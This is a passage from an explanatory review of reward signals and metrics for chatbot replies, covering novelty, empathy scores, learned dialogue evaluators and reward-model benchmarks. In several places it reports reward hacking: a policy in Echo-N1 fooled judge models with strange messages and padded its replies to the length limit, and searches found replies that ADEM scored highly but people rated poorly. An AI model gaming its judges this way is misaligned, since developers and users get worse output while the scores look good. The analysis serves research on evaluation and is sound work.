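### Rewarding variety and quality together

Zhang and colleagues, who built *NoveltyBench*, combined the two qualities in a score they called utility:

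$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i.$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ differs from all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is its quality from 1 to 10 according to a reward model. The researchers assumed that after each answer a user has a probability $p = 0.8$ of asking for another. A perfect answer given ten times has a utility of only 2.2. Ten different answers have a utility of 5 if each is of quality 5, and 1 if each is gibberish of quality 1.

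| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |

Variety alone would be a bad reward. The smallest Llama model gave more than twice as many distinct answers as the largest one, but its utility was lower because its answers were worse. A policy trained only to raise the number of distinct answers could produce far more of them by writing random words. The Gemma models' lead in utility may be partly an artefact, since the reward model that judged quality was built on Gemma 2.

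*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) used a combined score for value and originality as a training reward. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on *NoveltyBench* prompts from real users and tested it on the hand-written ones. The number of distinct answers rose substantially, and utility did not change significantly. Each new answer adds to utility, so utility should have risen if the additional answers were as good as the old ones. The individual answers therefore probably became somewhat worse on average, at least by the reward model's scores, although the paper presents the result as more novelty with no loss of quality.

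How much a user gains from this trade depends on $p$. If people always take the first answer, $p$ is 0 and utility equals the quality of that answer, which was higher for the larger models. As $p$ rises, the utility of the smaller, more varied models gets closer to that of the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed a value of 0.8, and they call for studies of how people use these systems.

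## Can a score tell whether a reply is empathetic?

A reply can be fluent and original and still leave a grieving person feeling ignored. Psychologists usually divide empathy into two parts. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and why. Affective empathy is responding to their feelings with feelings of one's own, such as sadness or concern. A program that scores replies has only their text, so it can measure at most the empathy that the text expresses.

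Researchers adapt their definitions to this limit. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, define affective empathy as recognising and validating the user's emotions, which a text can do whether or not its writer feels anything. They add proactive empathy, or helping the user feel able to act.

### Three supportive behaviours

One of the best-known empathy scores is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Annotators labelled about 10,000 exchanges from the support network TalkLife and from Reddit, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. It gives a reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for each of three behaviours:

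- Emotional reactions: expressing warmth, compassion or concern.
- Interpretations: showing an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences.
- Explorations: asking about feelings and experiences that the person hasn't mentioned.

Suppose a user writes, "My grandmother died on Sunday. We used to cook together every weekend." The table gives plausible scores for three invented replies.

| Reply | Sentiment | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
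|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She's in a better place! Great things are coming your way!" | Very positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I understand how you feel." | Neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I'm so sorry. Weekends must feel empty without her. What did you like to cook?" | Negative | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A reward for positive sentiment, like the DeepMoji score in the MIT experiments, would favour the first reply, which most grieving people would probably like least. EPITOME's three scores rank the replies more sensibly, but they measure whether a behaviour is present, so a wrong interpretation still counts. "That must be devastating" could get a high score as a reply to someone who is relieved to be divorced. A policy could also learn to apologise, name a feeling and ask a question in every message, which would soon sound mechanical.

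### Rewarding the user's next feeling

If a cheerful reply can hurt, a developer might instead reward a reply for how the user feels afterwards. Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried this without a live user in *HappyBot*. They trained a classifier to recognise sentiment and used it to label the messages in recorded conversations. They then trained a second network to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from the conversation and the chatbot's reply. They used this prediction, which was right about 71% of the time, as the reward.

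The researchers compared this chatbot with one they rewarded for the sentiment of its own replies. They trained each chatbot partly on its reward and partly to imitate human replies. Three crowdworkers rated each version's replies in 50 conversations on five-point scales.

| Source of reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
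| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| A person | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

When someone described freezing before a roller coaster ride, the chatbot trained on the sentiment of its own replies answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The other chatbot answered, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared."

The ratings are weaker evidence. Each average comes from 150 ratings, so if individual ratings varied by about one point, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 difference in empathy between the two rewards. The gain in relevance is larger and harder to attribute to chance. Perhaps the prediction network mainly trained the chatbot to respond to what the user had said, since irrelevant replies rarely improve anyone's mood.

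The user's next message is also an imperfect sign of good support. If the grieving user answers the question about cooking, the answer may well be sadder than "thanks", even though the question helped. A reward for positive sentiment would penalize the reply for that sadness.

### Rewriting replies with PARTNER

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) used EPITOME as a reward in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. Their system, PARTNER, edits a reply that someone has already written by adding, replacing or removing sentences. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

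$$r = w_e r_e + w_f r_f + w_c r_c + w_m r_m.$$

The first term, $r_e$, is the change in the reply's total EPITOME score, which runs from 0 to 6. The second, $r_f$, is the reply's fluency, measured by a language model. The third, $r_c$, measures whether a new sentence fits with the rest of the reply. The last, $r_m$, measures how well a model can predict the original post from the reply. It works like the backward term in the coherence reward of Li and colleagues and discourages sympathy that would fit any post.

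PARTNER's edits greatly raised the automatic empathy score, but the researchers had trained PARTNER to raise that score. The human evaluation is more informative. Graduate students in clinical psychology compared PARTNER's edits with those of other systems and generally found PARTNER's more empathetic and more specific to the post. However, the students were not the people who had asked for help.

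### Echo-N1 and the longer reply

More recent projects take the reward from a language model that judges replies instead of from a classifier. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters on two such rewards, one for sounding human and one for empathy. They work at NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions.

For the first reward, a judge classified each reply as written by a person or a machine. The researchers initially used off-the-shelf language models as judges, but the policy learned to fool them with strange messages, and its reward kept rising. The researchers saved some of these messages as a test and trained their own judges.

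| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary replies | Accuracy on messages that had fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Trained to judge the reply alone | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained to judge the reply in its conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The researchers used the judge that was given the whole conversation, although the judge given only the reply scored best in this table. When they trained a chatbot on the reply-only judge's verdicts, the chatbot wrote natural-sounding sentences that ignored what the user had said. Training with the other judge gave better results.

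Zhang and colleagues compared a scalar reward model with a generative one. Both learned from preference pairs that came mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini inferred what each user was like, wrote replies of different quality and improved the weaker ones. The annotators who had worked on the original conversations then checked the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this approach because they expected annotators to judge replies by their own tastes instead of the user's. The reward models therefore learned largely from Gemini's inferences about what users want.

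The scalar model chose the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, and the generative model did so in 93.3%. The generative model's test was harder because it had to choose correctly in both orderings of the two replies.

When the researchers used the scalar model as a reward, the policy's replies grew until they hit the length limit. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and the scalar model had apparently learned to give higher scores for length itself. The generative model compared each new reply with a reference reply and gave a reward of 1 if the new one was better and 0 if not. The researchers saw no such growth with this reward.

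A binary reward limits what a policy can gain from any one fault. If each extra sentence adds 0.1 to a scalar score, the policy gains by continuing to add sentences. Under the binary reward, a reply that already beats the reference gets no more reward for being longer. Zhang and colleagues also tried these changes on the scalar model. Comparison with a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and a binary reward delayed it further, but neither removed it. The generative judge probably helped too, but the stable run also included the human-likeness reward, so the judge's contribution is hard to isolate.

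The final chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult conversations with simulated users, whereas the original model failed in all 30. The conversations were scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that had helped create the training data. The paper's conclusion mentions human evaluation, but its results section reports no ratings from people. In many conversations, the chatbot scored well on helping the user think through the problem but poorly on emotional support, which most people would expect an empathy reward to improve.

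In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler binary reward for answers to long posts about mental health. They trained a network to place a post close to a professional counsellor's answer and far from generic answers, answers with the wrong emotion and answers to other posts. The policy earned one point if its answer was close enough to the post, and another if it first wrote an analysis of the person's emotions, beliefs and aims in the required format. This reward can steer a policy away from irrelevant answers, but it can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one if both are close enough to earn the point. Human raters nonetheless ranked the system's answer first 44.3% of the time. The researchers had also trained the system on 200 answers written by people, with analyses that a psychology professional had checked, so the reward may explain only part of this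 result.

### Simulated users

These rewards score one reply at a time, but support often takes several turns. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *RLVER* by having the policy talk to simulated users. A language model plays each user from a description of their personality, situation and hidden aims. After each of the policy's replies, the language model updates the user's emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100. The final score is the reward for the conversation.

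The researchers call this reward verifiable, but only the number that the simulated user reported can be verified. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SentientBench from 13.3 to 79.2. The benchmark's users are also language models, so the result mainly shows that the model had learned to please users like those in its training.

One final score also gives little information about which replies helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, score each turn by how much closer it brings the user to having their needs met. A judge model tracks how far the user's cognitive, affective and proactive needs are from satisfied, as three coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$. The reward for turn $t$ is the reduction in distance:

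$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

Suppose a user starts at (−3, −6, −2), a distance of 7 from the origin, with comfort as the greatest need. A reply that improves the affective coordinate by 2 reduces the distance to 5.39 and scores 1.61. A reply that improves the proactive coordinate by 2 reduces it to 6.71 and scores 0.29. Even good advice therefore scores low at this point.

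Rewarding the change also prevents a careless reply from getting credit for a conversation that was already going well. MICA combines this reward with the discounted sum of later rewards, so a question can get credit for an improvement two turns later.

The researchers tested MICA mainly on EMPA, a set of 30 difficult conversations in which Gemini plays the user and judges the replies. They also adapted this benchmark for training. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.7 to 58.2 on EMPA, but only from 51.5 to 54.2 on EmoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about emotions, and from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Some of this difference is to be expected, because MICA trains a model to converse, not to answer questions. It could also mean that the model learned to write what this kind of judge scores highly. Replacing the judge during training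 changed the EMPA score by less than 3 points, which rules out dependence on one particular judge model but not on scoring preferences that language models share.

### Criteria that change with the conversation

MICA's starting coordinates reflect what each user needs, but its criteria for judging replies stay fixed. Huang and colleagues argue that the criteria should change too, because someone may want comfort at first and advice later. Their method, CARE, writes a new rubric at every turn, with a weight for each of the three kinds of empathy and detailed criteria under each. As with other rubrics, the reward is a weighted sum, here of the reply's average score for each kind.

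In one example, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. CARE gave proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. The reply averaged 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 on these dimensions, for a total of 3.25. Swapping the proactive and affective weights would have lowered the total to 3.05, so the weights alone made little difference. This fits an experiment on SentientBench, in which the full method scored 91.4, compared with 64.2 with equal weights and 41.6 with the same general criteria at every turn.

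Human choices helped train the model that writes the rubrics. People compared pairs of replies to real users' messages, with three judgements per pair, which gave 2,800 preference pairs. The model earned a higher reward when its rubric gave the preferred reply a better score. On 166 new pairs, the trained model's rubrics gave the preferred reply a higher score 59.4% of the time, a lower score 29.1% of the time and the same score otherwise. The untrained model's rubrics favoured the preferred reply 49.3% of the time. Each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

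The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method and had three language models judge the results. They also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose among the three systems' replies without knowing which system wrote each one. The last column gives each system's share of those choices, excluding ties.

| Training | SentientBench, DeepSeek as judge | EMPA, DeepSeek | EMPA, Gemini | EMPA, GPT-5.5 | People's choices |
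|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | not tested |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 24.6% |
| MICA | 79.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 23.9% |
| CARE | 91.4 | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 | 51.5% |

The judges and people agreed that CARE was best. But every judge ranked MICA above RLVER, often by a wide margin, while people chose the two almost equally often (104 and 107 times). RLVER's gains on SentientBench didn't carry over reliably to EMPA, where two of the three judges scored it below the untrained model.

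People compared single replies in 50 contexts, so the comparison could have missed an advantage that MICA builds up over a whole conversation. Huang and colleagues also had to reproduce MICA themselves. Their version scored 28.1 on EMPA with Gemini as judge, about half of what MICA's own paper reports for the same base model, so people may have seen a weaker system than the original. The untrained model wasn't among the choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether people prefer RLVER or MICA to a model without empathy training.

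CARE's lead doesn't extend to warmth. On the latest version of EQ-Bench, all three judges rated CARE less warm than MICA, with GPT-5.5 giving CARE 7.8 and MICA 10.6. People still preferred CARE's replies, perhaps because they valued useful understanding more than a warm tone. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, so more warmth isn't always an improvement.

### Do language-model judges agree with experts?

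Much of this evidence depends on language models' judgements of empathy. Kumar, Groh and colleagues (2025) tested those judgements in *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Experts, crowdworkers and language models used four sets of criteria from psychology, communication research and natural language processing to annotate 200 real conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support.

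The researchers used the experts' agreement with one another as the benchmark. This agreement was generally high, but lower for vague or subjective criteria. Across all four sets, the language models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers.

This is good evidence for using language models to identify defined behaviours, such as whether a reply acknowledges a feeling. The judges in RLVER and MICA have a harder task because they must estimate how a particular person's feelings changed. Kumar and colleagues' experts were also outside readers, so their agreement doesn't show how the person with the problem felt. The conversations they read came from people rather than from a policy trained to maximise the judge's score, like the one that gained undeservedly high scores from Echo-N1's early judges.

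### The same words with an AI label

How a reply feels also depends on who the reader thinks wrote it. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI. They labeled the replies as human or AI independently of who had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as AI-written.

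Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of labels in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathetic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feelings and care. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

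A score computed only from the text gives a reply the same number whether it is labeled as human or AI. It therefore can't capture whether the recipient believes that someone cares about them, or how much that belief matters to them. This wouldn't affect training if the AI label lowered every reply's rating equally, because training depends on differences between replies. But Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the label lowers ratings more for some kinds of reply than for others. Suppose people rated two replies as follows.

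| Reply | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| "My heart aches for you." | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| "It sounds as if you've had to be strong for everyone else." | 6.0 | 5.7 |

A reward model trained on ratings from raters who were told a human wrote the replies would favour the first reply, but users who know they are talking to a chatbot would prefer the second. Developers can reduce this error by telling raters that an AI wrote the replies. Even then, the model would learn an average reaction, and users probably differ in how much they mind getting a reply from an AI.

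For some uses, scoring supportive behaviour is enough. A developer who wants an assistant to stop answering news of a death with a list of funeral homes needs to know whether the reply acknowledges the loss, and a classifier can usually detect that. Such scores can also help people write better replies. In *Human–AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-Based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2023), Sharma and colleagues gave some of 300 TalkLife volunteers a writing assistant based on PARTNER. Replies written with it scored 19.6% higher on the empathy classifier. Other TalkLife users, who didn't know which replies had involved AI, found the assisted replies more empathetic in 46.9% of comparisons and the unassisted ones in 37.4%. That difference is modest, and Rubin and colleagues' findings suggest that it might shrink if readers knew about the assistant.

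## Do models trained on human ratings agree with people better?

Researchers chose in advance what most of these scores would measure, such as shared words, laughter or signs of sympathy. The alternative is to train a network to predict people's ratings of replies. Networks trained this way agree with people better about single replies, but there is much less evidence of improvement on whole conversations.

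### ADEM

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, built ADEM, an early model trained on human ratings. They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The replies came from two systems that picked existing messages, a neural network that wrote its own, and people who wrote new replies for the study. Crowdworkers rated how appropriate the replies were, from 1 to 5. Each reply got only one rating, which let the researchers cover more replies for the same money. They also asked about other qualities, but the raters either disagreed too much or gave answers that closely followed their ratings of appropriateness.

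ADEM takes the conversation, the reply and a reference reply as inputs. A network that has already learned from dialogue turns them into vectors $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{x}^{\top} M\, \mathbf{y} + \mathbf{g}^{\top} N\, \mathbf{y} - \alpha}{\beta}.$$

$M$ and $N$ are matrices of learned weights, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the initial scores between 1 and 5. The first term compares the reply with the conversation, and the second compares it with the reference. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the squared difference between ADEM's scores and people's ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings of 616 test replies.

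| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.15 |
| ADEM without the reference | 0.36 |
| ADEM without the conversation | 0.36 |
| ADEM | 0.44 |

ADEM did much better than word overlap, and using both comparisons helped. The test conversations were new to ADEM, but its training data included other replies from the same four sources. When the researchers left one source out of training and tested ADEM on that source's replies, the correlation averaged 0.13, and for one retrieval system it was 0.03. Some of this drop is expected because replies from a single source probably vary less in quality. But a reward model has to score replies from a policy that changes throughout training, so agreement on unfamiliar replies matters more than the 0.44 correlation.

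Lowe and colleagues also report a system-level correlation of 0.954. That figure compares only four averages, and one of the four "systems" was people.

ADEM's scores also stayed close to the average rating. In one conversation, the last message asked whether the oysters had been worth the wait. The rater gave the reply "they were!" a 5 and "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it." a 3, but ADEM gave them 3.1 and 3.4. The researchers attribute the narrow range to the squared error, which heavily penalises a wrong guess at either end of the scale. A narrow range wouldn't matter much for a reward, but ADEM also put these two replies in the wrong order.

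A model that predicted these ratings perfectly could still provide a poor reward. Lowe and colleagues point out that people often rate generic replies highly because such replies are appropriate in many conversations. A policy trained to maximize ADEM's scores might therefore have moved back towards the dull answers developers were trying to eliminate.

### Searching for ADEM's favourite replies

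*Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) describes a harsher test. The researchers searched a collection of replies for the one that ADEM scored highest in a given conversation, then asked people to rate it. The average rating over 250 samples was 1.9 out of 5. They also planned to have people re-rank ADEM's top five replies, but most were so bad that the annotators had no preference. The researchers found several simple changes that make a reply worse to a person but leave it with a high score.

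The formula helps explain this. In a given conversation, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are fixed, so the score reduces to

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{y} + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \frac{M^{\top}\mathbf{x} + N^{\top}\mathbf{g}}{\beta}.$$

ADEM therefore ranks replies by how far their vectors extend in one direction. Good replies may tend to lie in that direction, but an unrelated reply can extend further. *Re-evaluating ADEM* suggests using a non-linear model, which would remove this weakness. But a more flexible model trained on the same few thousand ratings would probably have other weaknesses.

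The correlation of 0.44 is for ordinary replies, while the search, much like reinforcement learning, finds the replies that ADEM overrates most. The average rating of 1.9 therefore better indicates what would happen if a developer used ADEM as a reward.

### Labels that need no raters

Many later researchers stopped training on human ratings. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* says this is because ratings are expensive and a model fitted to them may work only for the topics and chatbots in its training data. Researchers can instead get free labels from recorded conversations by having a program treat the real next message as good and a random message as bad.

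*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward based on the +1 and −1 labels described in the first section with people's judgements. The chatbots chose each reply from 20 candidates, one of which was the real next message while the rest came from other conversations. The reward for a conversation was the number of real messages chosen minus the number of random ones. Fifteen judges rated 500 conversations from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The rewards correlated with the judges' average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91 on all three.

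These are some of the highest correlations in dialogue research, but the comparison was easy. The 500 conversations were five versions each of 100 conversations, including one version with only the real replies and one with only random replies. In one random version, a speaker says that someone's mother must appreciate their help, and the answer is "is it bad that i hate pumpkins and trees?" The average reward was 7.8 for the real version and between −7.1 and −2.9 for the other four, so much of the correlation probably comes from the gap between real conversations and disjointed ones. That would also explain why the correlations were almost the same for three different qualities.

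The result supports using the reward to teach a chatbot to stay relevant. It provides little evidence about whether the reward can choose between two relevant replies, because the labels contain no information about which one people would prefer. A reply from another conversation is labeled −1 even if it is suitable. Word-overlap metrics have a similar problem when they compare a reply with a single reference.

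A network that predicts this reward also needs a long history. In their earlier study, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues found only weak correlations with the labels when the network read one or three sentences, and the best results when it read 25. This is partly because the labels depend on the number of random replies in the whole conversation. The researchers had inserted those replies from the beginning, so a network that reads only the last few sentences would miss them.

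### Twenty-three scores on ten datasets

The researchers behind each of these scores usually tested it on their own data. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* compares 23 scores with human ratings on ten datasets. Four scores did best overall on single replies, and all four learned mainly from free labels or from examples built for the purpose:

- USR combines a language model's estimate of fluency with a check on relevance and a check on whether the reply uses the facts supplied to the chatbot.
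- GRADE tracks how the topics of successive messages are connected.
- USL-H combines scores for grammar, sense and likelihood.
- DEB learned to tell relevant replies from irrelevant ones that people had written to be misleading.

The table gives turn-level Pearson correlations for these four, for ADEM, and for two scores that compare the reply with a reference. BERTScore matches words by their vectors, so two words can match without being identical.

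| Score | Topical-Chat | Persona-Chat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| USR | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| GRADE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| USL-H | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
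| DEB | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

ADEM, the only score in the table trained on people's ratings of dialogue, did worse than METEOR on all six datasets. It did best on Twitter, the source of its training data. The other scores also tended to do best on familiar material, and five different scores came first across the six datasets. USR, for example, reached 0.50 on ConvAI2 but showed almost no agreement with people on DailyDialog.

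Surprisingly, the average of all the scores matched or beat the best single score on four of the six datasets, perhaps because the scores made different mistakes.

The replies matter as much as the topic. USL-H's correlation was 0.11 on the DailyDialog ratings in the table but 0.69 on a second set of DailyDialog ratings. The replies in the second set came from people and a simple neural network, while those in the table came from two stronger systems. The conversations shown to raters also differed slightly in length, but USL-H probably did better on the second set because telling a person's reply from a weak chatbot's is easier than ranking two competent replies.

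Agreement also depended on which quality people had rated. On one dataset where people rated how well each reply fitted the conversation, GRADE reached 0.68 and HolisticEval, a score built for that dataset, reached 0.67. USL-H agreed best with people on whether a reply was specific.

Most of these scores did not track people's ratings of whole conversations well. On one dataset of complete chats, including some with Google's Meena, USR and USL-H had correlations with people's ratings below 0.1, GRADE had −0.03 and DEB had −0.13. DynaEval, which was trained to distinguish intact conversations from deliberately damaged ones, reached 0.50. But on a larger set of 2,200 conversations, which averaged 27 messages each, its correlation was 0.09. FlowScore had the highest correlation on that set, at 0.15.

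FlowScore nonetheless correlated at 0.91 with people's ranking of the 20 chatbots in that set. Averaging over about a hundred conversations per chatbot removes most of the random error in a score. This helps someone choose a chatbot, but FlowScore agreed with people about which of two conversations was better at a rate close to chance.

### Tests of current reward models

Developers have since returned to human judgements, now as preference pairs and in much larger numbers, and they train far larger networks on them. To compare these reward models with earlier scores, we can convert correlations into the share of correctly ordered pairs, under the same bell-curve assumption as for BLEU:

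$$\text{share correct} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho_P}{\pi}.$$

ADEM's correlation of 0.44 converts to 64% agreement, and its 0.13 on an unfamiliar source converts to 54%. GRADE's 0.57, the best result in the table above, converts to 69%. In the Chatbot Arena comparison by Chang and colleagues, reward models agreed with users' choices 77% to 78% of the time. This suggests progress on single replies, although the Chatbot Arena material was easier in one respect, because always choosing the longer answer matched users' choices 65% of the time.

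Researchers usually report this kind of accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the best-known set. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a chosen and a rejected reply. People checked the labels by hand, but many pairs, such as working code and code with a bug, test correctness more than taste.

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark may not produce a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the leading reward models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training. The paper introduces a larger test, with 18,593 prompts and preferences from a wide range of people, and checks it against the results of actual training.

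*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original test, with new prompts written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. The paper reports that scores on the new test correlate highly with how well reward models work in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new test has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every group except ties, the reward model has to pick the best of four replies, all written by language models.

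The format probably accounts for part of the 20-point drop. Random guessing gets 50% with two replies and 25% with four. If its errors were independent, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would rank the chosen reply above all three rejected ones in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of cases. The errors aren't fully independent because all three comparisons involve the same chosen reply, so the drop from 90% would be smaller.

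Other tests check for particular weaknesses. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model responds to small changes in content but not to changes in style, and RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world use. A reward model could do well on most of these tests and still be a poor judge of humour or warmth.

### Six qualities behind one number

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't show why a reward model prefers a reply. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one at −0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means a 90% chance that people prefer the short answer. But the higher score could reflect the answer's correctness, its brevity or both.

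The benchmark MRMBench tests for such qualities separately. For each quality, researchers train a small classifier to predict an answer's grade using only the internal state from which the reward model computes its score. The reward model itself stays unchanged. If the classifier succeeds, that state must contain information about the quality. The grades come from two existing datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the other five qualities.

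The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for four of the reward models on the harder, three-grade version of the test.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM, 8 billion parameters | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Eurus, 7 billion | 79.8 | 72.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
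| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 79.3 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 21.4 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

No reward model did well on everything. GPM had the highest average and came first on harmlessness and correctness, but it tied for seventh on coherence among the 16 models in the main results. Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may emphasise some qualities over others, or that training on a single score may fail to balance them.

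The results are less informative than they look, for two reasons. First, a classifier can find information about coherence in a reward model's internal state even if that information doesn't affect the final score. Second, on the easier, two-grade version, five reward models got exactly 90.9% for complexity. This would happen if their classifiers gave every answer the more common grade, in which case we can't learn anything about the reward models from the figure.

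Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train a chatbot. For every quality, a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark correlated above 0.8 with how often its chatbot's answers beat those of the untrained version. For most qualities, the comparison used AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the winner. The ten reward models differed only in their starting model and the amount of data, so more data could explain both the better benchmark scores and the better chatbots.

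The internal states may have a more practical use. The researchers grouped the states of graded answers into clusters. During training, they discarded any reply whose state was far from all the clusters, on the assumption that its score was unreliable. The chatbot trained this way had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for discarding the same number of replies at random. This is promising but weak evidence, because it comes from a single training run.

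### Preference pairs that differ over several turns

In all these tests, the reward model mostly scores one reply at a time, as it does in training. Raters need much more time to compare two long conversations than two answers, so developers collect few comparisons of long conversations. When two conversations differ only in the last message, the label can still teach a reward model to give a lower score to a reply that doesn't take into account what the user said earlier. But these pairs contain little information about faults that develop over several turns.

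In *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues tried to fill this gap without raters. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the opening of a recorded conversation twice, for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the assistant answered normally. In the other, it made up a request similar to the user's and answered that instead. If the user asked what to cook for a friend who can't eat nuts, the assistant might answer as if the user had asked for a quick dinner. The program leaves the made-up request out of the transcript and labels this conversation as the worse one.

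The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

In a test on longer conversations, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model chose which one to send. The resulting conversations were rated higher than those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. But the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the training pairs and played the user. The reward model may have learned to choose what Gemini rates highly, and no people rated the conversations.

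Models may also learn less about coherence from the new pairs than the pairs' length suggests. Anyone can spot an answer to the wrong question by reading only that question and its answer. But to notice that the assistant recommends a nut roast four turns after hearing about the allergy, a reader has to remember the earlier conversation. Gemini wasn't instructed to write contradictions of this kind, and the judge's instructions mentioned relevance, accuracy and creativity, among other things, but not consistency between turns.

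### Average taste and individual taste

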